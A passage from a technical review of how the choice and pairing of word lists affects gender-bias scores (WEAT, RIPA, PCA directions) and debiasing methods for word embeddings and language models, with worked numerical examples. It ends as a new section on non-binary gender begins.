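Changing the form of the scored word had a similar effect. When direct bias was measured with the pair she–he, "surgeon" scored as male and "surgeons" as female. Across 230 occupations, the average kappa between singular and plural scores was 0.46 for direct bias and 0.56 for the neighbourhood metric. Yang and colleagues' condition on grammatical form applies only to attribute words, but these results suggest that neutral words need consistent forms too.

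If some pairs were simply better than others, they should do better on words whose gender is already known. The team tried 26 animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster", and 58 trait words based on the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a psychological questionnaire from 1974 that classes "assertive" as masculine and "compassionate" as feminine. These are the kappas between the expected gender and the direction given by direct bias for six of the pairs:

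| Pair | Animal names | Trait words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| her–his | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| woman–man | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| girl–boy | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| mother–father | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| female–male | 0.08 | 0.01 |

No pair came first on both tests. Mother–father did best on traits but poorly on animals, while woman–man was among the best on animals but close to chance on traits. The animal list is also flawed because it counts "dog", "lion" and "tiger" as male and "duck" and "goose" as female. All five words also name the whole species, so a pair that failed to class "dog" as male may not have been wrong.

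The experiment tests a harsher case than normal practice, because Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs to reduce the effect of each pair's quirks. But they ranked occupations using only the she–he pair, so the criticism applies to that ranking.

It also applies to the analogy in their title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The vectors for "man" and "woman" are already very close (a cosine of 0.77), so subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the third word's vector, and the answer is usually one of that word's near neighbours. For example, the embedding completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples". In a standard collection of analogies, using man–woman as the first pair gave the right answer for 76 per cent of the singular–plural pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "homemaker" appears because it is similar to "computer programmer",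 not because of gender.

### Shuffling the partners

A second kind of experiment keeps all the words and changes only who is paired with whom. A small example shows why this should affect some methods and leave others alone. Suppose that word vectors had only two coordinates, one for gender and one for generation:

| Word | Gender | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| father | 1 | 1 |
| mother | −1 | 1 |
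| son | 1 | −1 |
| daughter | −1 | −1 |

With the right partners, generation cancels:

father − mother = (2, 0) and son − daughter = (2, 0)

With the partners swapped, it doesn't:

father − daughter = (2, 2) and son − mother = (2, −2)

The average difference is (2, 0) in both cases, because the average of the differences always equals the difference between the two column averages. WEAT compares column averages, so shuffling has no effect on it. Shuffling also has no effect on any gender axis computed by averaging the differences within pairs.

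Principal component analysis, in contrast, finds the line along which the individual differences are longest. In the matched case, that line is gender, which accounts for all the variation. In the shuffled case, gender and generation account for half each. If the generation coordinates were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, generation would account for 80 per cent after shuffling, and the analysis would return generation as the "gender direction".

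Antoniak and Mimno ran this experiment on word embeddings trained on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from spring 2016, using 20 resampled versions of the text to show how much the results vary by chance. With Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs in their original order, one component dominated. After shuffling, none did, even though two of the ten pairs, mother–father and female–male, happened to stay together.

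The words at the two ends of the main component also changed. In the original order, "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant" were at one end, and "his", "himself", "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard" (a New York baseball pitcher) were at the other. In a shuffled version, "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were at the same end. The component still related to gendered words but no longer separated male from female.

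Shuffling had the opposite effect on the eight social class pairs, which included rich–poor, richest–poorest and affluent–impoverished. The first component explained more of the variance after the shuffle. The example with generations suggests a possible reason. The shuffled list pairs "richest" with "inexpensive" and "luxury" with "poorest", so the superlative no longer cancels out and may produce a strong component of its own. The original list was also only partly aligned, since it paired the noun "luxury" with the adjective "cheap". Whatever the cause, a larger share of explained variance doesn't prove that a list captures its concept better.

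Antoniak and Mimno found similar effects for some other lists whose words have no obvious partners, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference. That makes sense for surnames, because every pairing is arbitrary.

Van der Togt and colleagues repeated the work in 2022. The original code wasn't public, so they wrote their own and asked Antoniak about missing details. They could not match the reported vocabulary sizes, but they found the same main pattern. Most matched lists had a strong first component, while shuffled lists showed a more gradual decline across components. In a few exceptions, the first component explained more variance for the shuffled list. In their shuffled gender direction, "mother" and "boyfriend" were at the same end.

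### Different lists for the same concept

Researchers can also replace a whole list. In embeddings of book reviews, Antoniak and Mimno measured how close each of six published lists of female words was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave consistent results for reviews of romances, but the results for history and biography varied widely. The choice of list could therefore change a researcher's conclusion about whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than the other.

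Some of that variation is expected, because one of the six lists contains occupations stereotypical of women, such as "nanny" and "receptionist", but no words that refer only to women. The reproduction also found large differences between the lists.

Another of their tests ranks the whole vocabulary along the line between the averages of two lists, then scores how far apart the lists are in that ranking, from 0 to 1. In Wikipedia text, Caliskan and colleagues' eight family words and pronouns for each gender scored 0.91. The long list from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, which has many rare pairs, scored only 0.38. The two nearly identical lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.05.

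For randomly generated lists in the same text, Antoniak and Mimno found that the more similar two lists were, the less variance the first component explained (a correlation of −0.67). Van der Togt and colleagues saw the same trend in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in both sets of book reviews. A list that works well in one collection of text may therefore need retesting in another.

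### Steering WEAT through the choice of words

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives a mathematical argument for why WEAT depends on its word lists, beginning with word frequency. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors, and in word2vec and GloVe the length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs. A word can therefore be equally associated with "he" and "she" in the training text and still have different cosines with them.

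In an invented example, the vector for "door" has length 5, "he" has length 3 and "she" has length 2. Multiplying "door" by either pronoun, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives 3. The cosines are then

cos(door, he) = 3 / (5 × 3) = 0.20

cos(door, she) = 3 / (5 × 2) = 0.30

WEAT would class "door" as leaning female, although only the lengths of the pronouns' vectors differ. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, WEAT gives an unbiased word a score of zero only if the two gendered words are equally frequent. They note that pairs such as man–woman are about equally frequent in most texts, so the problem often goes unnoticed. The problem is harder to rule out for rare pairs and for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

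The second part of the argument is a demonstration that the choice of gendered words can reverse a result. The team compared "door" with "curtain", using one gendered word on each side:

| Gendered words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | WEAT's result for "door" compared with "curtain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0 | more male |
| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
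| woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0 | more female |

The large effect sizes are uninformative. With two scores, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the gap divided by the standard deviation is always 2 or −2. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", the test statistic was only 0.001, but the effect size was still 2. The p-values are also uninformative, since there are only two ways to divide two words into two sets.

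The demonstration doesn't prove that a normal WEAT, with eight or more words per set, is as easy to manipulate. But the change of sign between masculine–feminine and woman–man doesn't depend on the faulty effect sizes. Both pairs look reasonable, so a researcher could get either result without trying to manipulate it.

### RIPA and the limits of its robustness

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA to replace WEAT. For a single pair (x, y), it is

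RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / (length of x − y)

The dot means multiplying and adding, as in the example with "door". With several pairs, the first principal component of their differences replaces the single difference. RIPA divides by the length of the difference but not by the lengths of w, x and y, which removes the frequency problem in the "door" example. Under the same idealised conditions, the score for word2vec is proportional to log [p(w given x) / p(w given y)]. This is a difference between two PMI values, like the score Belem and colleagues used to find neutral words.

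They also argue that the choice of pair hardly matters as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector, and that replacing man–woman with king–queen would have a negligible effect. When Zhang and colleagues made that swap, 91 of the 320 occupations (28 per cent) changed direction.

The two results are compatible, because the mathematical argument has a condition that real pairs don't meet. The average cosine between the difference vectors of the ten gender pairs was 0.5, far above the average of zero for random words. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, wide enough that many words will lie on the male side of one difference vector and the female side of another. Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs gave more similar results for occupations when their difference vectors were more similar.

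One way to deal with this is to report the range of scores. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) calculates RIPA scores with every pair of female and male words from its WEAT lists, in sets of ten embeddings, and reports the lowest, median and highest.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used RIPA in an experiment on the list of gender-specific words that a debiasing method should leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used a classifier to extend their list of 218 such words, and the extended list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the debiasing method but replaced the list with a rule. They computed one direction from definitional pairs such as man–woman and another from stereotypical pairs such as doctor–midwife, and debiased a word only if its projection on the stereotypical direction was larger than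 on the definitional one.

| Share of strong analogies that remained after debiasing | Classifier's list | Rule with two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate, such as king–queen | 16.5% | 94.9% |
| Stereotypical, such as doctor–nurse | 80.0% | 36.7% |

With the classifier's list, debiasing did roughly the opposite of what its designers intended. The rule may have had an advantage, because its second direction came from stereotypical analogies and the test used similar ones. Still, the two columns differed only in which words were exempt.

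The same study shows how hard it is to find neutral words by sampling. The team drew 200 frequent words at random, assuming they would be neutral. But in the Wikipedia text itself, before any embedding, "ballpark" had a male association of 0.254 and "hormonal" a female association of 0.326, both stronger than the male association of "king" (0.058). On average, the embedding did not make these 200 words more gendered, but it strengthened the associations of definitional and stereotypical words. For example, the female association of "nurse" grew from 0.190 to 1.047.

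### Mixing pronouns, nouns and names

A contextual model has many vectors for each word, so researchers can see what a single pair captures before adding others. Sedoc and Ungar (2019) did this with ELMo and BERT in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification of Contextualized Word Representations*. They collected the vectors of "man" and "woman" in many sentences and applied principal component analysis. The first component separated the two words cleanly.

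Then they added a second pair, either Mary–John or boy–girl. With Mary–John, the first component separated the names from the nouns, and with boy–girl, it separated adults from children. A debiasing method that removed the first component would have removed the difference between names and nouns, or between adults and children, even though each pair looks like a sensible addition to a gender list.

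Part of the problem arises because Sedoc and Ungar analysed the word vectors themselves rather than the differences within pairs. Subtracting "woman" from "man" and "girl" from "boy" should remove most of the difference in age, just as subtraction removed generation in the example with father and mother. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about methods that pool all the words.

The pair female–male was a problem for a different reason. The ELMo vectors for "man" and "woman" separated well along the components from John–Mary, but not along those from female–male. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that people seldom use "male" and "female" as words for people, and instead use them for animals, as in "the male parrot", or to point out an exception, as in "the male model". The pair also did badly in Zhang and colleagues' tests on animals and traits.

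List length also matters, because a few pronouns have little influence when pooled with hundreds of first names. Sedoc and Ungar recommend processing pronouns, nouns and names separately and then combining the results, so that each kind of word counts equally. Their evidence is mainly plots for a handful of pairs, and they leave a systematic comparison of lists to later work.

### How much a short list can reveal

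Even a well-chosen list is only a sample of the words that could stand for a concept. WEAT's permutation test doesn't fully account for this. When it compares science with arts, it reshuffles the science and arts words but never replaces the gendered ones.

In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) object that WEAT averages each word's similarities before calculating statistics, which hides how much the individual similarities vary. To illustrate, they simulated two groups of eight words with no real difference between them and picked a sample with an effect size of 1.27. In the raw data, the two groups' average distances to one set of stereotype words differed by between 0.005 and 0.061, with 95 per cent confidence. For the other set, the difference could have been zero. A large effect size can therefore occur with a small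 difference in cosine.

They also report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 simulated samples had an effect size at least that extreme. This figure looks far too high. With eight words in each group and no real difference, effect sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a value as extreme as 1.27 should occur in about 1 per cent of samples or fewer. The objection to averaging doesn't depend on that figure, but the simulation is weaker evidence against WEAT than it seems.

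Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's comparison with neutral words is more convincing. Manzini and colleagues had measured religious bias by the average cosine distance between words for religions and stereotypes, and treated a value of 0.859 as a sign of bias because unrelated words should have a distance of 1. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured the distances from the same religious words to neutral words such as "hamburger" and "puzzle". About 44 per cent of these distances were at least as far from 1 as 0.859 is.

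They propose a Bayesian model instead, which gives a range of plausible values rather than a single score. For each attribute word, it estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes of the word's own group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral descriptions of people, and unrelated neutral words. Each word's estimate is also based partly on the estimates for other words, which helps when a list is short.

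The ranges were often wide. In three embeddings, words for a religion were not systematically closer to stereotypes of that religion than to stereotypes of the others. Only gender words showed noticeable differences for individual words, and only in some of the embeddings. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak advise using longer lists. Longer lists would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't correct a fault that all the words share, such as a difference in frequency between the male and female columns.

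### Sensitivity tests in 2026

Recent studies sometimes include such tests from the start. Guilbeault and Desikan found that more abstract English words tend to be closer to the male end of a gender axis, then repeated the analysis in other languages with several sets of pairs. In Chinese, the correlation between male association and concreteness was −0.111 with five pairs and −0.193 with ten. Replacing "elder brother" and "elder sister" with the written pronouns for "he" and "she" gave −0.168. The correlation was negative in all three versions, but it was about three quarters stronger with ten pairs than with five.

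Dutch and Estonian show how far the choice of pairs can go:

| Pairs behind the gender axis | Dutch | Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Five pairs | −0.268 | −0.124 |
| Ten pairs, including those five | −0.292 | −0.141 |
| The five pairs with one left out | −0.148 to −0.339 | −0.052 to −0.165 |
| "Man" and "woman" alone | +0.239 | +0.054 |
| Five pairs, two of them pronouns | +0.217 | no gendered pronouns |

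A researcher who used only *man–vrouw* in Dutch would have concluded that male words are more concrete. The most male words on that axis include *prutser* ("bungler") and *mafkees* ("weirdo"), and the most female include *moederschap* ("motherhood") and *seksualiteit* ("sexuality"). Guilbeault and Desikan's explanation is that *man* is also an informal term of address, so the axis mixes gender with slang.

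The Dutch pronouns fail because they have double meanings, which is why Klein and colleagues left them out of their list. *Zij* means both "she" and "they", so the "female" end of the *hij–zij* axis consists of words such as *wij* ("we") and *hun* ("their").

Discarding pairs that give an unwelcome result is risky. To guard against this, Guilbeault and Desikan state that they chose the five Dutch pairs before looking at any results, and they publish the results for the pairs they rejected. They also checked the axis on 27 Dutch word pairs that they hadn't used to build it, and in every pair the male word was closer to the male end.

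In both languages, every axis made from several unambiguous pairs gave a negative correlation. The tests provide little evidence about alignment, because most of these axes average the differences within pairs, and shuffling the pairings wouldn't change them. For English, the researchers rely on their earlier finding that the measure is robust to the choice of pairs.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues' 2026 study of images uses two extra lexicons, one of pronouns and nouns for people and one of first names. Unlike the lists of five and ten pairs above, these two have no words in common, so a result that appears with both cannot come from a few shared entries.

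### Why comparing lists can't identify the right one

When two lists give opposite results, either at least one of them is unsuitable for the question or they measure different things, and the comparison doesn't show which. Lists that agree may still share a fault. For example, all the gender lists in these experiments have only a male and a female column, so agreement among them is no evidence that two columns are enough.

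To choose between lists, a researcher needs a standard from outside the experiment, but each possible standard has a weakness. Held-out gendered pairs, like the 27 in Dutch, can show that an axis separates male words from female ones, but not that it captures meaning rather than stereotype, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs sorted stereotypical words about as well as definitional ones. Lists of known stereotypes can be out of date, and lists of supposedly correct answers can contain ambiguous words, as the animal names did.

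The best list could also be defined as the one whose scores best predict how a system treats people. This standard works only if the scores predict such treatment at all. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) tested this with WEAT and found that its scores do not correlate with bias in applications.

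## Experiments that remove gender from the words classed as neutral

A word on the wrong list distorts a bias score, but it does more harm in debiasing, where a program changes the model itself according to which list each word is on. The debiasing methods of 2016 to 2022 worked on static embeddings and BERT-sized models that developers have since surpassed. They still show most clearly what a misplaced word does, and methods for larger models build on them.

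### Neutralise and equalise

The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016 starts from the gender direction g and has two steps. Neutralising takes each word on the neutral list, subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g, and rescales the rest to length 1:

new w = (w − gender part of w) / length of (w − gender part of w)

Equalising deals with listed pairs such as grandmother–grandfather. It gives both words the same non-gender part, ν, which is the average of the two vectors with its gender part removed. It then places the words at equal distances on either side:

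new w = ν ± √(1 − (length of ν)²) × g

In this invented example, each word's vector has two coordinates. The first is gender, with negative values for female, and the second stands for everything else. All vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two words is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates.

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
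|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| grandmother | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.71, 0.7) |
| grandfather | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.71, 0.7) |
| cosine of babysit and grandmother | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| cosine of babysit and grandfather | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Neutralising alone leaves "babysit" closer to "grandfather", because the vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" differ in the second coordinate as well. Equalising removes that difference. The average of the pair is (−0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and √(1 − 0.49) is 0.71.

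In the same example, if "grandmother" is wrongly put on the neutral list, neutralising moves it to (0, 1) and removes the part of its meaning that separates it from "grandfather". If "nurse" starts at (−0.6, 0.8) and is wrongly put on the gendered list, the method doesn't move it, so it keeps all its bias. Both errors must have occurred in practice, since the classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to extend their gendered list made many mistakes.

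The method worked well in its developers' own tests. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the top 150 she–he analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6 per cent after. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

### Gender left among the neutral words

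She–he analogies mostly test the direction that the method has just removed, but gender can also affect how close neutral words are to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that removing the gender direction from both "receptionist" and "softball" eliminates 67 per cent of the similarity between them. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations closest to the "softball" end of the softball–football axis, but they did not measure indirect bias across the vocabulary.

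In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the embedding debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues and the one from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. The second embedding is trained to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg excluded the words that each team had listed as gendered and ranked the rest by how strongly they had leaned male or female before debiasing.

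In one test, a clustering program sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups without gender labels. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in either test. Gonen and Goldberg also checked whether words that had leaned male still had mostly male-leaning neighbours.

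| Test | Neutralise and equalise, before | After | Gender in one coordinate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between original leaning and male neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hide bias instead of removing it. They worry more about programs that screen job applications than about analogies. Such a program could learn from past decisions to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using a gendered word.

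Some of what the experiments recovered may be subject matter rather than gender. The most male words included "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman", and the most female ones included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding". A clustering program could separate sport from clothing and childcare even in an embedding that held no information about gender. The worry about job applications remains, because a screening program could use subject matter as a stand-in for gender.

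"Mums" was also among the most female words, although Gonen and Goldberg had excluded every word on the gendered lists. The lists evidently lacked it, so the method would have treated it as neutral. But correcting such errors would not have changed the main result, because the lists determine which words lose their gender component, and the similarities between "nurse" and "receptionist" lie mostly in the other dimensions.

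### Four classes instead of two

Neutralise and equalise gives every word outside the gendered list the same treatment. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019) proposed a finer division in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, with four classes:

- 223 feminine words and 223 masculine ones, both from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*.
- 1,031 neutral words, which two annotators picked from the 3,000 most frequent English words.
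- 166 stereotypical words, all of them professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues' data.

They trained a small network to produce a new vector for every word. The training rewarded it for keeping feminine and masculine words recognisable as such, for placing neutral and stereotypical words at right angles to the gender direction, and for retaining enough information to reconstruct the original vector. Neutral and stereotypical words share a single term in the training formula, so the method in effect has three classes, which are feminine, masculine, and neutral or stereotypical. Unlike neutralise and equalise, it explicitly protects gendered words.

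The main test, SemBias, has 440 items of four word pairs each. One pair is gendered by definition (waiter–waitress), one is stereotypical (doctor–nurse), and two have nothing to do with gender (such as dog–cat). The program picks the pair whose vector difference is closest in direction to the difference between "he" and "she". The correct choice is the definitional pair. In 40 of the items, that pair had not been used in training.

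| Embedding | Definitional pair chosen | Stereotypical pair chosen | Definitional, 40 unseen items | Stereotypical, 40 unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Neutralise and equalise | 84.1% | 9.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Reconstruction only, no word classes | 82.7% | 8.2% | 62.5% | 17.5% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 8.0% | 65% | 15% |

On the unseen items, neutralise and equalise more than doubled the share of stereotypical choices. The gendered list may have lacked some of the words in these pairs, and the method would then have erased their gender. The row without word classes shows a version that Kaneko and Bollegala trained only to reconstruct the original vectors. This training alone reduced stereotypical choices from 10.9 to 8.2 per cent, and adding the word classes reduced them by only another 0.2 points. On the unseen items, the word classes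 reduced them by one more item out of 40. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a finer division of words reduces stereotypes.

Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, object that four-class lists take a long time to compile and that it may not be obvious which class a word belongs in. Researchers disagree about clothing, for example. Kaneko and Bollegala want to keep the link between "bikini" and female words because a shopping site could use it for recommendations, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues classed all clothing as neutral.

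Kaneko and Bollegala then tried to do without lists in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2021), arguing that lists are inconvenient to prepare for every type of bias and are probably incomplete. Their program turns each word's WordNet definition into a vector, treats that vector as the unbiased meaning, and trains the new embedding to agree with it while suppressing whatever the definition doesn't cover. The method assumes that dictionaries are objective, and in effect it relies on the judgements of lexicographers instead of those of list-makers.

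### A random division of the words

A contextual model has no fixed table of word vectors to edit, so a debiasing method has to change the model itself. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) did this by further training. They averaged each attribute word's vectors over many sentences, then trained the model to reduce the following loss in every layer:

loss = sum of (average vector of a · vector of t)² over all attribute words a and all occurrences of neutral words t

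A second term penalises changes to the vectors in sentences that contain attribute words.

They included a test of whether the division of words matters. For comparison, they pooled the attribute and neutral words and assigned them to the two roles at random. They applied three SEAT tests for gender to five models, for 15 results in all:

| Version | Results with significant bias, out of 15 |
|---|---|
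| Original models | 10 |
| Debiased with the proper division | 4 |
| Debiased with a random division | 10 |

The effect therefore depended on how the words were divided into roles, and was not a side effect of further training. BERT itself was an exception, with two significant results under the proper division and one under the random division.

The drop in accuracy depended less on how the words were divided. RoBERTa's average score on five language tasks fell from 80.6 to 68.7 with the proper division and to 66.5 with the random one. ALBERT's fell by similar amounts. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to further training.

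The loss also removes more than gender. Suppose that the products of "nurse" with "he" and with "she" are both 0.3. Because they are equal, "nurse" shows no gender bias, but the loss is still 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. To bring the loss to zero, training has to remove everything that "nurse" shares with "he" and "she", including the fact that all three refer to people.

### ADEPT's loss, with two neutral words

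ADEPT, the method of Yang and colleagues, compares the groups with each other instead. It first averages the vectors of all the male words over many sentences, and does the same for the female words. It then converts the distances from each average to the neutral words into shares that add up to 1:

share of neutral word n for attribute a = exp(−distance(a, n)² / 2ρ²) / sum of the same expression over all neutral words

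Nearer words get larger shares, and the constant ρ sets how quickly the share falls with distance. In an invented example with two neutral words, let 2ρ² be 1:

| | Squared distance to "engineer" | Squared distance to "nurse" | Share of "engineer" | Share of "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male average | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Female average | 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

For instance, the male share of "engineer" is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.73.

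The bias loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two rows of shares. To calculate it, one takes the midpoint of the rows, here (0.5, 0.5), measures how far each row diverges from it, and averages the two results. For the male row, using natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.73 × log(0.73 / 0.5) + 0.27 × log(0.27 / 0.5) = 0.11

The female row gives the same value, so the loss is 0.11. If training changes the female distances to 1 and 2, the rows match and the loss is zero, even though "engineer" is then closer than "nurse" to both averages.

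The loss would also be zero if the female distances were 4 and 5, because the shares would again be 0.73 and 0.27. Both neutral words would then be closer to the male average. Writing out the squared distances shows that the loss is zero exactly when all neutral words have the same projection on the line between the male and female averages. Neutralising sets that projection to zero, but ADEPT's loss would also be zero if every neutral word leaned equally male. The method therefore still relies on a straight gender direction, although Yang and colleagues present it as an alternative to one.

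The loss uses only the averages, so it doesn't compare "uncle" with "aunt" directly. As with WEAT, shuffling the words within each column wouldn't change the result. Pairing the words still helps indirectly, because it makes both averages likely to cover the same concepts.

A second term in the loss penalises differences between the debiased model's vectors and the original model's. ADEPT leaves the model's 335 million parameters unchanged and trains about 2 million additional numbers, called a prompt, that the model processes along with its input.

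### ADEPT against the older method

Yang and colleagues compared ADEPT with Kaneko and Bollegala's method on BERT-large. One test was StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated one. The language modelling score reflects how often the model prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one, so guessing gives about 50. The stereotype score is the percentage of meaningful choices that are stereotypical, ideally 50.

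| Measure | Original | Kaneko and Bollegala | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling score, all subjects | 84.2 | 58.0 | 83.9 |
| Language modelling score, gender | 86.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Stereotype score, all subjects | 58.2 | 51.5 | 55.4 |
| Stereotype score, gender | 59.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |
| SEAT, names with career and family | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| SEAT, gendered terms with mathematics and arts | 0.42 | −0.81 | −0.57 |
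| SEAT, gendered terms with science and arts | −0.26 | −0.94 | 0.13 |

Under the older method, the overall language modelling score fell almost to the level of guessing. The overall stereotype score of 51.5 is close to the ideal of 50, but a model that guesses also scores about 50. The stereotype score for gender, the bias the method was meant to correct, didn't change.

Yang and colleagues plotted the word vectors and found that the older method had pushed gendered and neutral words far apart, as one would expect from a loss that removes everything they share. ADEPT kept the words' relative positions and moved the members of each pair closer together.

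The gap of 26 points probably exaggerates the difference between the two losses. For StereoSet, Yang and colleagues used ADEPT after only 500 training steps, because the test relies on BERT's original prediction layer and they wanted to change the model as little as possible. If the older method ran for longer, its vectors had more time to drift away from those the layer was trained on. The older method's settings also came from experiments on smaller models. When Yang and colleagues retrained the models for specific tasks, the older method still did worse, but by a smaller margin. Its accuracy at recognising paraphrases was 70.3, compared with 83.1 for the original model and 84.6 for ADEPT.

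ADEPT's own gains are modest. Its gender stereotype score improved by less than four points on 149 examples, a difference of about five answers, and one of the three SEAT results moved further from zero.

### Sentence counts for each word

Yang and colleagues also tested two rules for the sentences behind the averages. One drops any attribute word that appears in fewer than 30 sentences, since an average over a few sentences reflects their subject matter as much as the word. The other uses equally many sentences for both members of a pair. Otherwise, if "waitress" had 1,000 sentences and "waiter" only 10, the female average would lean towards restaurants. They applied the rules to a version of the method that retrains the whole model:

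| Sentences | StereoSet language modelling score | StereoSet stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 86.67 | 62.34 | 52.29 |
| At least 30 per word | 85.98 | 61.85 | 53.05 |
| Equal numbers within pairs | 86.73 | 62.33 | 53.44 |

CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 50 is again ideal. The stereotype score improved by only 0.5 points with the first rule and 0.01 with the second. The CrowS-Pairs score became slightly worse with both, by the equivalent of two and three of the 262 sentence pairs in its gender section. Yang and colleagues concluded that both rules help, and adopted them. The rules are sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that they make a difference.

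### Factual and stereotypical gender in larger models

Recent studies try to remove stereotypes from larger models while keeping what they call factual gender, which is part of a word's definition. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried this with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and looked for the internal directions that carry gender into the next word. Their method erases directions tied to stereotypes but keeps those tied more closely to factual gender.

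The method needs both kinds of list. It uses 219 stereotyped professions to identify the signal to erase and 13 pairs, such as king–queen, to identify the signal to keep. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that erasing one signal leaves the other intact if the two are independent and lie in directions at right angles to each other. They add that these conditions are unlikely to hold in real models.

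To measure the outcome, they took professions they had not used for debiasing and estimated how strongly each kind of gender affected the model's choice between "he" and "she". These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Version | Effect of stereotypical gender | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Stereotypes erased, nothing protected | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Stereotypes erased, factual gender protected | 0.140 | 0.209 |

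With protection, the model kept more factual gender information but also more of the stereotypes. The factual effect still fell by 37 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the stereotypical effect.

Veloso and Schütze (2026) looked for the reason in *GKnow*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. They used lists of both kinds of words to build matching factual prompts, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", and stereotypical ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". The expected next word in both examples is "she". For each type of prompt, they found the smallest set of internal connections, or circuit, that reproduces at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour. Circuits found for one type also worked well on the other.

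Some overlap is inevitable because both tasks give the same answers and need the same mechanisms to produce them. Stronger evidence came from Veloso and Schütze, who disabled the neurons most relevant to stereotypes and found that the models became much worse at predicting factual gender. Some bias tests scored this as an improvement because they don't measure whether the model still predicts "she" for a sister.

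According to *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026), removing an estimated grammatical gender direction can also erase the legitimate difference between the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation if social stereotypes have contaminated the estimate.

*Acmite* (October 2026) criticises swapping predefined group terms as too sensitive to wording, and represents stereotypes as broader concepts instead. A small add-on to the model becomes active only when the input resembles one of these concepts. Otherwise, the original model answers unchanged. In tests on three language models, the method reduced gender bias while largely preserving performance on other tasks. Someone must still choose the stereotype concepts, which requires the same judgement as deciding that "nurse" is a stereotype and "queen" is not.

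## Adding non-binary gender to a paired list

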